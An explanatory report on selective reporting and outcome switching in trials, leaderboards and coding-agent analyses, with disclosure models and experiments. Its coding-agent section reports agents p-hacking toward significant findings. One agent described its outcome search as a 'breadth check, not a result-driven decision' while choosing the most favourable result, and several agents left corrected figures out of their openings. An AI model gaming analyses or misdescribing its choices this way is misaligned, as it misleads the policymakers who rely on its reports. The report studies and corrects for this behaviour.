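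These figures include many harmless changes. The most common kind, in 61% of trials, was a clearer or more specific definition of an outcome. The two reviewers initially agreed on how serious the changes were in only 74% of the trials. A late entry in the register also doesn't prove a late decision, since researchers may have changed the plan earlier and updated the register later.

The latest register entry is the wrong document to check, because a researcher can edit it to match the paper. Holst and Haslberger (2023) examined the full history of the register entries for 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. They found changes to primary outcomes in 55% of the trials and major changes in 23%, and the latest version of the entry often did not show them. By contrast, *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* compared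 papers with the last version of the entry and found different primary outcomes in only 8 of 45 trials (18%). The field is different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The problem also occurs outside randomised trials. An education ministry might judge a programme by tracking an outcome before and after the programme is introduced, which researchers call an interrupted time series. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* compared the protocols and reports of 42 such studies of health interventions. At least one planned outcome was missing from 60% of the reports, and 26% contained an outcome that was not in the protocol. The researchers gave a reason for only 28% of the discrepancies.

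Checking has become much cheaper than it was for Goldacre and colleagues. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* used language models to compare early register entries with the results researchers later posted on the same register. The method correctly identified 96% of missing outcomes and 98% of added ones, and cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial. Register entries have a standard format, which journal articles lack. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) used small open-source models to judge whether a registered outcome and a reported one were the same. On a scale where 1 means no missed matches and no false ones, the best single model scored 0.75 and a vote among three models scored 0.78. For now, a ministry that wants cheap checking should probably ask for plans and results on the same form.

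### Unpublished attempts on Chatbot Arena

Even when every proposer must use the same measure, a proposer can test several versions of a proposal and submit the one that scores best. A list of planned outcomes would not reveal this selection. Such selection happened on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry then converts the votes into a score for each language model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

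Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard's organisers let some companies test several private variants of a model at once and publish only the score they liked. Between January and March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard, while Google had ten and academic laboratories had none. The researchers identified the variants by collecting about 5,800 votes on the site and using the anonymous models' answers about who they were. They regard their counts as conservative. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after suspecting that the site was showing Cohere's model to visitors too rarely.

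"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulation of a company whose variants had an average score of 1200. The paper puts the gain from choosing the best variant at about 100 points with ten variants in its summary of findings, but at about 50 points with 20 variants in its description of the simulation. In a test on the real site, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names, without telling the organisers, and it scored 1069 and 1052. Four models from other companies or laboratories stood between those scores, so luck alone could have moved the model past them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

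The result for identical models is about what noise would produce. The site's margins of error were around 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. The higher of the two scores would overstate the model's true score by about 6 points, the highest of ten by 17, and the highest of 27 by 22.

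So most of a gain of 50 or 100 points would have to come from real differences between the variants. In the tutoring example, everything the firm gained by choosing was error, whereas these variants may differ in merit, and testing several is an ordinary way to develop a better product. The published score is still too high because it includes the winning variant's luck, and a company allowed to submit only one variant is at a disadvantage. In another simulation, this kind of selection let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one.

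A variant can also win more votes without being more useful, which is the measure bias described earlier. When Singh and colleagues raised the site's share of their training data from zero to 70%, their models' win rate on a test that closely tracks the site's rankings rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks.

Singh and colleagues contacted the organisers in November 2024 about how often the site showed each model. The next month the organisers published a policy that promised consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues still saw disparities. They have since asked the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once.

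A policymaker without access to the site's data would have had little evidence to work with. One hint was how quickly the top model changed. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th, and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think a company is unlikely to develop two leading models within a week unless it is testing several at once. The policymaker would have learned more by asking each company how many variants it had tested and whether customers would get the one on the leaderboard.

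### Rerunning an AI agent to measure selection

A coding agent is a language model that can read files and write and run code. Researchers increasingly give these agents a dataset and a question and let them do the whole analysis. This makes it easy to search through many analyses, but it also gives the policymaker a new way to check the result, because anyone with the agent's instructions can reset it and run it again on different data.

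Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, first measured how bad the problem was by simulating 100 trials of an employment-support programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured after 6 and 12 months. They told a coding agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and left it free to choose the outcome, the follow-up, the group of participants and the details of the regression.

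| Agent | Usable reports | Significant at the 5% level | Median number of tests stated in significant reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 (98%) | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 (88%) | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 (74%) | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 (54%) | 378 |

If the 18 combinations of outcome and follow-up were independent, choosing among them would produce a significant result 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna's choices among groups and regressions must also have raised the rate.

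Gunsilius and colleagues then developed a way to correct the p-value. It works as follows.

1. Save the agent's instructions, the code for its chosen analysis and the p-value it reported, p.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without repeating any participant within a subsample. In the simulated trials, each contained a tenth of the participants. Run the saved code on each subsample, and call the subsample favourable if it gives a p-value of p or less.
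3. Restart the agent with the original instructions on some of the favourable subsamples and some of the others. It has no memory of the first run and no sign that this is a rerun.
4. After each rerun, ask the agent to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it settled on, and check whether they match the original ones.
5. Calculate f, the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent chose the original analysis again, and g, the same share for the other subsamples.

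The selection multiplier is

λ = f / (p × f + (1 − p) × g),

and the corrected p-value is λ × p. If there is no true effect, a fraction p of datasets will be favourable, so the denominator is the agent's overall probability of choosing this analysis. The multiplier therefore measures how much likelier the agent is to choose the analysis when it looks good. By Bayes' rule, λ × p is the probability of a p-value this low among the datasets on which the agent would have chosen this analysis. If the agent chooses it equally often either way, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

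For example, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. It reported an increase in employment with a p-value of 0.025. In the reruns, it chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. The multiplier of 1.72 raised the p-value to 0.043. A limited number of reruns gives only an estimate of the corrected p-value, so their test requires an upper bound on it to be below 0.05. The bound was 0.052, so the finding failed.

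In the simulated trials with no effect, GPT-6-Luna's typical multiplier was 19. The correction reduced its false approvals from 98% to 5.1% in those trials, and from 97% to 5.9% on data from three real studies with a fake treatment.

The correction also fails some good programmes. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real employment effect of 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected it 79% of the time and the corrected test 49%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the detection rates were 99% and 88%. The correction also takes a lot of computing, since the 5.1% figure required 640 reruns for each result. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so there was no estimate of the multiplier. The method treats such cases as failures.

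The method rests on several assumptions:

- **The instructions do not depend on the data.** If a person looks at the results and then rewrites the instructions, the reruns miss that part of the selection.
- **The participants are independent draws from the same population.** Whole schools or countries can serve as the units instead, but the method does not cover time series.
- **The p-value would be correct for an analysis fixed in advance.** If the measure is biased, it would not be.
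- **The agent's code and descriptions are accurate.** The method also needs the comparison in step 4 to be right.
- **Selection is at least as strong in the subsamples as in the full data.** More precisely, any shortfall in the multiplier must disappear as the samples grow.
- **The agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again.** That chance must not shrink towards zero in larger samples, and very open-ended instructions make this less plausible.

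For a policymaker, the first assumption is the main weakness when the proposer has a stake in the result. A firm could run the agent 20 times with slightly different instructions and submit only the best run. The reruns would measure the agent's choices within that run but miss the firm's choice among the 20.

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for rerunning it. In an analysis of immigration and support for the welfare state, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and described this in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then picked the outcome with the clearest negative estimate, and the reruns gave a multiplier of 2.42. Good behaviour on one task also may not carry over to another. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually declined to lead with the most significant result, and its multiplier was 1.00, but it reported false findings in 74%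 of the simulated trials.

The agents often disclosed their searching. In the simulated trials, three of the four agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings for the number of tests they had run. But the corrected figure appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports of significant findings, depending on the agent, so a ministry that read only the first paragraph would usually have missed it.

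### How far to trust each sign

**A missing outcome** is the easiest sign to act on, because the ministry can ask for the result. There may be a good explanation for the omission. One trial team told Goldacre and colleagues that they were saving their cost results for a later paper, though they had not mentioned this in the first one. The check fails if the firm never listed the outcome. The ministry can partly address this by asking for the questionnaires and the list of variables in the dataset, which show what the firm measured. If a firm lists 50 outcomes in advance and reports them all, none will be missing, but the ministry will know k and can set the pass mark accordingly.

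**A measure that changes between documents** is most informative if the firm changed it after it could see the results and the change made the result better. The ministry should compare the earliest dated version with the final report and also ask for the result on the original measure. Some changes have honest reasons, such as a pandemic that closes the schools, and most of these are easy to explain at the time. The sign is useless if the first document is vague, because a plan to measure "engagement", for example, would fit attendance, homework or library loans equally well.

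**Results clustered just past the pass mark** can reveal selection when many proposals are compared. In the reruns on the minimum-wage data, the agents' p-values bunched just below 0.05. The agents could choose among several measures of employment, and chose each at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result.

A single narrow pass does little to show whether the firm selected its measure after seeing the results. When a useless programme passes on one measure fixed in advance, its z-statistic is below 2 about 54% of the time. If the firm picked the best of ten independent measures, this falls only to 49%. For a good programme with a true effect of 2.5 standard errors, just 14% of passes are that narrow. A narrow pass is therefore a reason to doubt the programme's merit, whether or not the firm had a choice of measures.

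Even across many proposals, clustering just above the pass mark reveals only some kinds of selection. If every firm presents its highest result, there is no jump at the mark, because a firm's highest result is no more likely to land just above 1.645 than just below it. A jump appears if firms stop searching as soon as a measure passes. If each firm had a useless programme and ten independent measures, stopped at the first pass, and presented its best result when nothing passed, results just above the mark would be about 27% more common than results just below it. A jump can also appear without any selection of measures, because firms whose programmes fail the test don't apply. To rule that out, the ministry would need to see the failures too.

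## What a picked result still tells the policymaker

A ministry that finds out a firm picked its best result may want to ignore the result altogether. That would waste information, because the best result of a good programme tends to be higher than the best result of a useless one. Suppose a good programme raises each of ten independent outcomes by one standard error. If the firm had fixed one outcome in advance, a z-statistic of x would be e^(x − 1/2) times as likely for a good programme as for a useless one. If x is instead the best of k results, the other k − 1 must all lie below it, and the ratio becomes

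e^(x − 1/2) × (Φ(x − 1)/Φ(x))^(k − 1).

For the firm's attendance result of 1.83, the ratio is 3.8 if the firm chose attendance as its measure in advance. If the firm picked the best of ten results, the ratio is 0.67, so the result counts slightly against the programme. The best of ten results averages about 1.5 for a useless programme and 2.5 for a good one, and 1.83 is closer to the lower figure. A best-of-ten result favours the programme only if it is above about 1.95.

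### Hidden results and silence

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) builds on a model that the economist Paul Milgrom published in 1981. A proposer sees N results and can show the policymaker up to K of them. The proposer can hide results but not fake them. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own. In the equilibrium that most of this research studies, the proposer shows the K best results. The policymaker expects this and assumes that no hidden result is better than the worst one shown.

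If the proposer can show everything, so that K equals N, hiding a result achieves nothing. Suppose each firm's programme has a single grade from A to D, and the ministry treats an unreported grade as average. Firms with an A or a B will report it. The ministry will then realise that a firm that doesn't report has a C or a D, so firms with a C will report too, to avoid being taken for a D. Only firms with a D then have no reason to report, and the ministry treats an unreported grade as a D. Economists call this unravelling. It requires that the ministry knows the firm has a grade and can check it.

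Unravelling stops if the firm has ten results and may show only one. The ministry cannot treat silence about the other nine as an admission, because the firm would have to withhold them even if they were excellent. It can only discount the result it sees, and the right discount depends on N, the number of results the firm could choose from. Farina and colleagues credit Fishman and Hagerty (1990) with showing that having more results to choose from does not always make the one shown less informative. Fishman and Hagerty studied the case where each result is either good or bad and only one is shown, and gave conditions under which that result eventually gives the policymaker no information as the number of results grows.

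A ministry that can read all ten results should do so. Suppose the measures are independent and a programme improves each by one standard error. A test that wrongly approves 5% of useless programmes would approve this one 26% of the time using one measure fixed in advance, 45% using the best of ten, and 94% using the average of all ten. The tutoring firm's ten results together are about 60 times as likely if the programme is useless as if it is good. But a policymaker often sees only the results the proposer chose to show.

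### When picking makes a result more informative

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) proved that whether a picked result is worth less than one chosen at random depends on the shape of the noise. The ministry sees one number in either case, either the best of k results or a single result chosen at random. To compare the two fairly, it sets a separate pass mark for each so that useless programmes pass equally often, then checks which mark lets through more good ones.

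Let F(x) be the probability that the error in one measure is at most x. The largest of k independent errors is then at most x with probability F(x)^k, by the same reasoning as in the formula for false approvals.

1. Find the pass mark y for which 1 − F(y)^k = 5%.
2. For a programme with merit θ, calculate the power, 1 − F(y − θ)^k.

The table gives the power for a merit of 1. The normal and exponential errors have a standard deviation of 1. The Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to model the largest of many values, has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The last column uses Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example on raising the pass mark. The false approval rate is fixed at 5% in all four columns.

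| Measures on the menu | Normal | Gumbel | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 45% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 68% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 5.6% |

With normal noise, picking helps the ministry a great deal. The largest of ten normal errors has a standard deviation of only 0.59, compared with 1 for a single error, so once the ministry raises the pass mark to allow for the higher average, it has a less noisy result than before. With exponential noise, picking makes the result noisier, raising the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 1.24. With Gumbel noise, picking the best of k adds log k to every result and changes nothing else, so raising the pass mark by log k cancels the effect of picking.

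To find the general rule, Di Tillio and colleagues redraw the noise distribution on a different scale in a 2018 version of the paper. Define

h(x) = −log(−log F(x)).

On this scale, replacing F with F^k lowers the whole curve by log k and leaves its shape unchanged. A false approval rate of 5% always corresponds to a height of −log(−log 0.95), or 2.97, on the lowered curve. With a larger menu, the curve therefore reaches that height further to the right. A merit of 1 has the same effect as moving one unit back to the left, and the power depends only on how far the curve drops over that unit:

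power = 1 − exp(−e^(D − 2.97)), where D = h(y) − h(y − 1).

If the curve gets steeper towards the right, a larger menu moves the pass mark to a steeper part, so D increases and the ministry gains. With normal noise, D rises from 1.77 for one measure to 2.46 for the best of ten. With Gumbel noise, the curve is a straight line and D is always 1. With exponential noise, the curve flattens and D falls from 1.05 to 1.00.

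The curve h gets steeper everywhere exactly when −log F is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of −log F bends downwards. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that a larger menu always helps the policymaker when −log F is log-concave, whatever the prior beliefs and the losses from each mistake, and always hurts when −log F is log-convex. A larger menu also helps with logistic noise, which resembles normal noise but has somewhat heavier tails. The theorem assumes that the density of the noise is log-concave, which excludes the heavy-tailed errors in the last column, but the calculation for those errors doesn't need the theorem.

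They also found that what the chosen result reveals as the menu grows without limit depends on the hazard rate of the noise, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), where f is the density and F the cumulative distribution. The hazard rate measures how quickly the remaining probability runs out as errors get larger. For normal noise it has no upper limit, and an infinitely large menu would reveal the programme's merit exactly. For exponential noise it is constant, and the result shown never becomes less informative than a result with Gumbel noise, which is why the power settles at 13.0%. When the proposer shows the n best results instead of one, the theorem needs a stricter condition, on f/F, but the conclusions for normal, Gumbel and exponential noise are the same.

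The normal column is often the relevant one for a ministry judging a large trial. Even there, picking adds information only compared with seeing one result chosen at random.

### A reason to let the proposer choose

Di Tillio and colleagues' 2018 version also gives a reason why a policymaker who could forbid selection might allow it. Suppose half of all programmes are good, with a merit of one standard error, and the ministry considers approving a useless programme as bad as rejecting a good one. Without a trial, it would approve a programme with probability one half. With a trial of one fixed measure, it approves 69% of good programmes and 31% of useless ones, or 50% overall. A firm that doesn't know whether its programme is good therefore gains nothing from paying for a trial.

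If the firm may show the better of two results, the ministry's best pass mark rises from 0.5 to about 1.01. The ministry then approves 74% of good programmes and 29% of useless ones, or about 52% overall, up from 50%. The firm will run the trial if those two extra percentage points are worth more to it than the two measures cost, and the ministry will then reject fewer good programmes and approve fewer useless ones. If the ministry insisted on seeing both results, the overall approval rate would return to 50% and the firm would not run the trial. The argument depends on the firm being free not to run the trial and on a third measure costing too much to be worth adding.

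The extra information a ministry gets from a picked result can help or hurt the firm. In the normal-distribution case where the firm reports the better of two results, Di Tillio and colleagues found that selection raises the firm's chance of approval if the ministry was initially inclined to reject, and lowers it if the ministry was inclined to approve. A ministry that would have approved almost everything uses the extra information to reject more.

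### When the policymaker does not expect selection

The ministry gets the gain from normal noise only if it raises the pass mark. The last row of the table shows the result when the firm had ten measures but the ministry thinks it had one, and so keeps the mark at 1.645. Half of all proposals are good, with a merit of one standard error.

| | Useless programmes that pass | Good programmes that pass | Share of approved programmes that are good |
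|---|---|---|---|
| One measure fixed in advance, mark 1.645 | 5% | 26% | 84% |
| Best of ten, mark raised to 2.57 | 5% | 45% | 90% |
| Best of ten, mark left at 1.645 | 40% | 95% | 70% |

Whether the unsuspecting ministry is worse off depends on how bad it considers each kind of mistake. A pass mark of 1.645 is the best choice for a ministry that considers a false approval about three times as bad as rejecting a good programme. Unexpected selection from two, three or four measures leaves such a ministry slightly better off than one fixed measure, because the benefit of approving more good programmes outweighs the harm of approving more useless ones. With five or more measures, it is worse off. This agrees with the 2018 version, in which a policymaker inclined to reject can gain from selection without knowing about it. But a regulator that has promised to keep false approvals at 5% would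 break that promise with only two measures.

The power of 45% depends on the ten errors being independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of measures and a pass mark adjusted to keep false approvals at 5%, the power is about 33%. With a correlation of 0.9 it is about 27%, hardly better than one fixed measure.

Bias in the measures can do more damage. In the earlier example with 200 pupils per group and τ = 0.1, about 30% of useless programmes would clear a pass mark of 2.57. If the biases were normal and independent, and the ministry could include them in the standard error, picking would help the ministry again.

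### When only the proposer knows the size of the menu

Suppose half the firms recorded one outcome and half recorded ten, and the ministry cannot tell the two groups apart. It needs a pass mark of about 2.35 to keep false approvals at 5% overall.

| | Firms with one measure | Firms with ten measures |
|---|---|---|
| Useless programmes that pass | 0.9% | 9% |
| Good programmes that pass | 9% | 61% |

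Overall, 35% of good programmes pass. If the ministry knew each firm's menu and set two separate pass marks, the figure would be 36%, so the ministry loses little by not knowing. The loss falls on the firms with one measure, whose good programmes would pass 26% of the time if the firms could prove they had no other measures. These firms would do better to start recording more outcomes.

Di Tillio and colleagues reached similar conclusions for a policymaker who thinks that menu sizes of one and two are equally likely. With normal noise, selection of unknown extent is often still better for the policymaker than one random result, and the uncertainty does almost no harm if the policymaker is strongly inclined to reject. With Gumbel noise, where known selection is harmless, uncertainty about its extent always leaves the policymaker worse off. When the menu size is uncertain, a very high result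 may also be stronger evidence of a large menu than of merit. A proposer might then prefer not to show its best result, and a simple pass mark would no longer be the best rule.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies how this suspicion affects the proposer. In its model, a firm first runs a public trial of its own design and must report the outcome. It can then run further trials in secret and show only the ones it likes. Only the firm knows how many it can run. If the ministry knew that the number was three, for example, the firm could prove it had hidden nothing by running three meaningless trials and showing them all.

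In their example, the ministry can reject the programme, pay for a pilot or fund the programme everywhere. These decisions are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the firm. The ministry pays for a pilot if the probability that the programme works is at least 1/3, and funds the programme everywhere if the probability is at least 2/3. Suppose the probability starts at 1/6. If secret trials were impossible, the firm's best public trial would raise the probability to exactly 1/3 half of the time, which would get the firm a pilot, and would rule the programme out the other half.

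Suppose half of all firms can afford a conclusive second trial in secret. A firm whose second trial goes well will disclose the result and win full funding, so a firm that discloses nothing after the public trial may have had a bad result. Its silence lowers the probability from 1/3 to 1/5, and the ministry rejects the programme. For a silent firm to get its pilot, the public trial must now raise the probability to 1/2, which it can do only a third of the time. Firms that couldn't afford a second trial fall under the same suspicion.

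Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the proposer could not gain by revealing the truth at that point. In the example, a probability of 1/3 is not credible, because a firm with a pilot would still like full funding. Their proof covers cases where the proposer always prefers higher decisions and better news leads to higher decisions. If the proposer's ideal public trial leaves only credible beliefs, the proposer can get as much as it would with no secret trials. Otherwise, for some distributions of the number of secret trials, every equilibrium leaves the proposer worse off by at least some fixed amount. This problem does not arise if the ministry can only approve or reject, because a firm with approval has nothing more to gain.

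*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) gives an example in which a pass can still justify adoption when even the first trial is secret. A policymaker starts with a probability of 1/2 that a product is good and will adopt it only at 3/4 or more. If the firm could run just one public trial, it would choose one that every good product and a third of bad products pass, because a pass would then raise the probability to exactly 3/4. If the firm can instead run the trial in secret a random number of times (once with probability 1/2, twice with probability 1/4, and so on), it chooses a stricter trial, which only a fifth of bad products pass. Over all the runs, a third of bad products pass at least once. The policymaker knows the distribution of the number of runs, so a single pass again raises the probability to 3/4, and both sides do exactly as well as with one public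 trial.

Arieli and Stewart proved that this works much more generally, including for decisions with more than two options. Their main result seems to contradict that of Dai and colleagues because it lets the policymaker believe anything after an unexpected result. A policymaker could, for example, react to unexpected proof that a programme works by concluding that it doesn't. Once Arieli and Stewart rule out beliefs that contradict the evidence, their condition for a proposer who only wants approval becomes the same credibility condition. In both papers, the proposer designs the trial, so a firm can make its test stricter to win trust, which a firm with one measure and a fixed pass mark cannot do.

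The firm may also choose how many results it has to pick from. In *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, a work in progress by Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), a proposer pays a constant cost for each result, shows the highest and cannot prove how many it collected. Even when each result is cheap, the proposer spends a significant amount in total, whereas the total would be small if the policymaker could see the number of results. The policymaker gains some information, but the spending is wasted from the proposer's point of view, because a policymaker who reasons correctly cannot be more optimistic on average after seeing the evidence than before.

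That changes somewhat if the proposer already knows whether the programme is good. Proposers with useless programmes may then search harder to imitate those with good ones. According to Lauermann and Wolinsky, they do so especially when very high results are not much rarer for useless programmes than for good ones, and this makes the picked result less informative. In other cases, proposers with good programmes search enough to make the result more informative.

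### How people respond to picked results in the laboratory

These models assume that policymakers discount correctly. Farina and colleagues tested this with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University, who played 30 rounds as either sender or receiver. In each round, a computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. In the yellow urn, 10% were marked A, 20% B, 25% C and 45% D.

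The sender saw the colour of the urn and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red, from 0 to 100. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for accurate ones. In the six treatments, K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50. Everyone knew both numbers.

If the sender had only one ball, an A raises the probability of a red urn to 82%. If the sender picked the best of ten balls, 65% of senders with a yellow urn would also have an A, and the probability falls to 60%. With 50 balls, nearly everyone has an A and the probability is barely above 50%. A larger menu hurts here because letter grades have a ceiling, whereas it keeps helping when results are normally distributed and have no ceiling. A ministry that receives star ratings or pass grades should therefore expect a large menu to destroy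 most of the information.

The table shows the correlation between the colour of the urn and the receiver's guess. The middle column shows what this correlation would have been if receivers had responded perfectly to how the senders actually behaved. The results come from the last 15 rounds.

| Balls shown (K) and available (N) | Predicted | With perfect receivers | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
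| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Senders mostly picked the best balls. When they could show every ball they had, they hid about a third of them, so unravelling was incomplete. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they showed at least 95% of the number allowed and instead influenced receivers by choosing which balls to show. Across all treatments, 56% of senders followed the predicted strategy in at least 12 of the last 15 rounds.

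With 50 balls, the messages were far more informative than predicted. Farina and colleagues attribute this to a minority of senders they call deception averse, who showed their best balls when the urn was red but often their worst when it was yellow, although this cost them money. They made up 9% of senders when senders could show at most 3 of 10 balls, and 17% when the limit was 3 of 50. With 50 balls, they earned about 51 points per round, compared with 65 for senders who followed the predicted strategy. A ministry should be careful about counting on such people, since a firm that depends on approval has more at stake than a student in a laboratory.

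Receivers discounted what they were shown, but not enough. When shown a single A, they guessed 82 on average if the sender had one ball and 64 if the sender had 50. Their guesses were too high in every treatment, by 5 to 12 points out of 100 compared with the best response to how senders actually behaved. When senders with no choice of balls showed nothing, the error was 10 points in one treatment and 15 in the other. Farina and colleagues can account for the pattern by assuming that some receivers discount correctly while others take everything at face value. These receivers knew the size of the menu and had 15 rounds of practice with feedback, advantages that a ministry usually lacks.

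Farina and colleagues also considered a rule that would force senders to show exactly K balls. With 10 or 50 balls, the rule would change very little, because senders already show nearly as many as they are allowed and could still pick which ones to show. With only one ball, the rule would stop senders from hiding a bad ball, but it would also stop deception-averse senders from holding back a misleading A. In a simulation of the one-ball treatment, the rule left the correlation at 0.32 if receivers responded as before, and raised it to 0.34 if they responded correctly on average to balls that nobody had picked.

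A rule that raises K is more promising. In theory, it always makes the evidence more informative. In the experiment, raising K from 1 to 3 increased the actual correlation from 0.26 to 0.62 when senders had 10 balls, but made no significant difference when they had 50. Reducing N is less reliable, because three balls picked from ten can be more informative than three drawn at random.

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, ran an experiment in Montreal that compared picked evidence with random evidence. The experiment simplifies a model from a 2017 paper with the same main title by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen. A project consists of two bins, each worth 50 points or nothing with equal probability. The proposer chooses one bin to open in front of the policymaker, who then decides whether to give up a fixed sum for the project. In half of the rounds, the proposer secretly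 sees the contents of one bin before choosing.

A proposer who sees a valuable bin should open it, and one who sees a worthless bin should open the other. If the policymaker expects this, a valuable opened bin is weaker evidence for the project, which is then worth 67 points on average instead of 75. A worthless opened bin means that both are worthless, so the project is worth nothing instead of 25. Whether the policymaker gains depends on the project's price.

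Proposers followed the predicted strategy 84% of the time. Policymakers again discounted good news too little. At a price of 70 points, they should have bought after good news when the bin was chosen at random, but not when the proposer had secret information. They bought 51% of the time in the first case and 46% in the second. Policymakers who knew that a computer was following the predicted strategy reacted more clearly, which suggests that some of those facing human proposers were unsure how the proposers would behave.

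The table gives average payoffs in points, calculated from how often participants made each choice. The policymakers' averages include those who played against the computer.

| Price of the project | Proposer, random bin | Proposer, picked bin | Policymaker, random bin | Policymaker, picked bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| 40 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| 70 | 29.2 | 33.7 | 69.9 | 68.4 |

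The policymakers gained from selection when the project was cheap and lost when it was expensive, as the theory predicts. With fully rational policymakers, the proposers should have lost from selection at prices of 10 and 70, but they had no significant loss at 10 and gained at 70. The experiment was small, with 18 pairs of people and another 18 policymakers who faced the computer. The random rounds always came first, so practice may explain part of the difference between the two conditions.

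## Setting the pass mark when the proposer keeps searching

The corrections for a known menu assume that the firm would try the same number of measures whatever the pass mark, but a firm that fails at a stricter mark has more reason to try again. Suppose the ministry learns that firms usually have ten measures and tests each at the Bonferroni level of 0.5%. About 4.9% of useless programmes then pass. If firms respond by recording 20 measures, the figure rises to 9.5%, and if the ministry then corrects for 20, firms can record 40. A firm with unlimited independent tries would eventually pass at any mark, after an average of 20 tries at the 5% level and 200 at the 0.5% level.

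In *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, McCloskey and Michaillat (2024) looked for a pass mark that gives the intended rate of false approvals after proposers adjust to it.

### A search that ends at a deadline

In their model, each try is a new dataset of the same size. The tutoring firm might repeat its whole trial with 400 new pupils and not report the earlier failures. The search ends at a random deadline, perhaps because the money runs out or a colleague leaves. The firm completes its next try before the deadline with probability g, which is the same however long the firm has already been searching.

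A result that passes is worth more to the firm than one that fails, and the firm keeps all its earlier results. Its best strategy follows from two observations:

1. **If nothing has passed yet, the firm should continue.** It can still submit its best failed result when the deadline arrives, so it loses nothing by trying again and might pass.
2. **If a result has passed, the firm should stop.** No later result could be worth more.

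Now suppose the programme is useless and passes any single try with probability S. Let A be the probability that a firm about to start a try eventually passes. The firm completes the try with probability g. It then either passes or is back where it started, so

A = g × (S + (1 − S) × A), which gives A = gS/(1 − g(1 − S)).

The ministry never hears from firms that fail to complete even one try. Among the rest, the probability of a false approval is A/g, or

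S/(1 − g(1 − S)).

McCloskey and Michaillat reach the same formula by adding up over the possible numbers of tries. Setting it equal to the desired rate a and solving for S gives

S = a(1 − g)/(1 − ag).

The average number of tries, counting one that the deadline interrupts, is 1/(1 − g(1 − S)). The false approval rate is therefore S times the average number of tries, and the solution is a Bonferroni correction for the number of tries that firms make at the new mark. If g is 0.8, firms with useless programmes average 4.2 tries at the 5% level and 4.8 at the corrected one. A ministry that mistakenly corrected for 4.2 tries would get a false approval rate of 5.7%, which is close to its target. If g is 0.99, these firms average 17 tries at the 5% level, and correcting for 17 tries would still let 23% of useless programmes pass.

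### One fifth of the usual level

In an earlier draft, *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2022), McCloskey and Michaillat chose a value for g using records of what happens to studies after they begin. In the model, 1 − g is the share of studies that never produce a result.

For social science, the draft uses 249 studies that Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits followed. Of these, 23 produced no results, which puts g at 90.8%. Researchers never wrote up another 45, and counting those as incomplete lowers g to 72.7%. For medicine, the draft uses a review by Dwan and colleagues of 4,563 approved studies with a known outcome. Researchers never started 14.4% of them, and adding those that stopped early raises the incomplete share to 23.5%, so g is between 76.5% and 85.6%.

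McCloskey and Michaillat settled on 80%. With a desired rate of 5%, this makes S 1.04%, so their rule of thumb is to use one fifth of the usual level. The one-sided pass mark rises from 1.645 to 2.31. For a two-sided test, which looks for harm as well as benefit, the draft raises the mark from 1.96 to 2.57, although the formula gives 2.56. The published article keeps the one-fifth rule, with a calibration to medical science.

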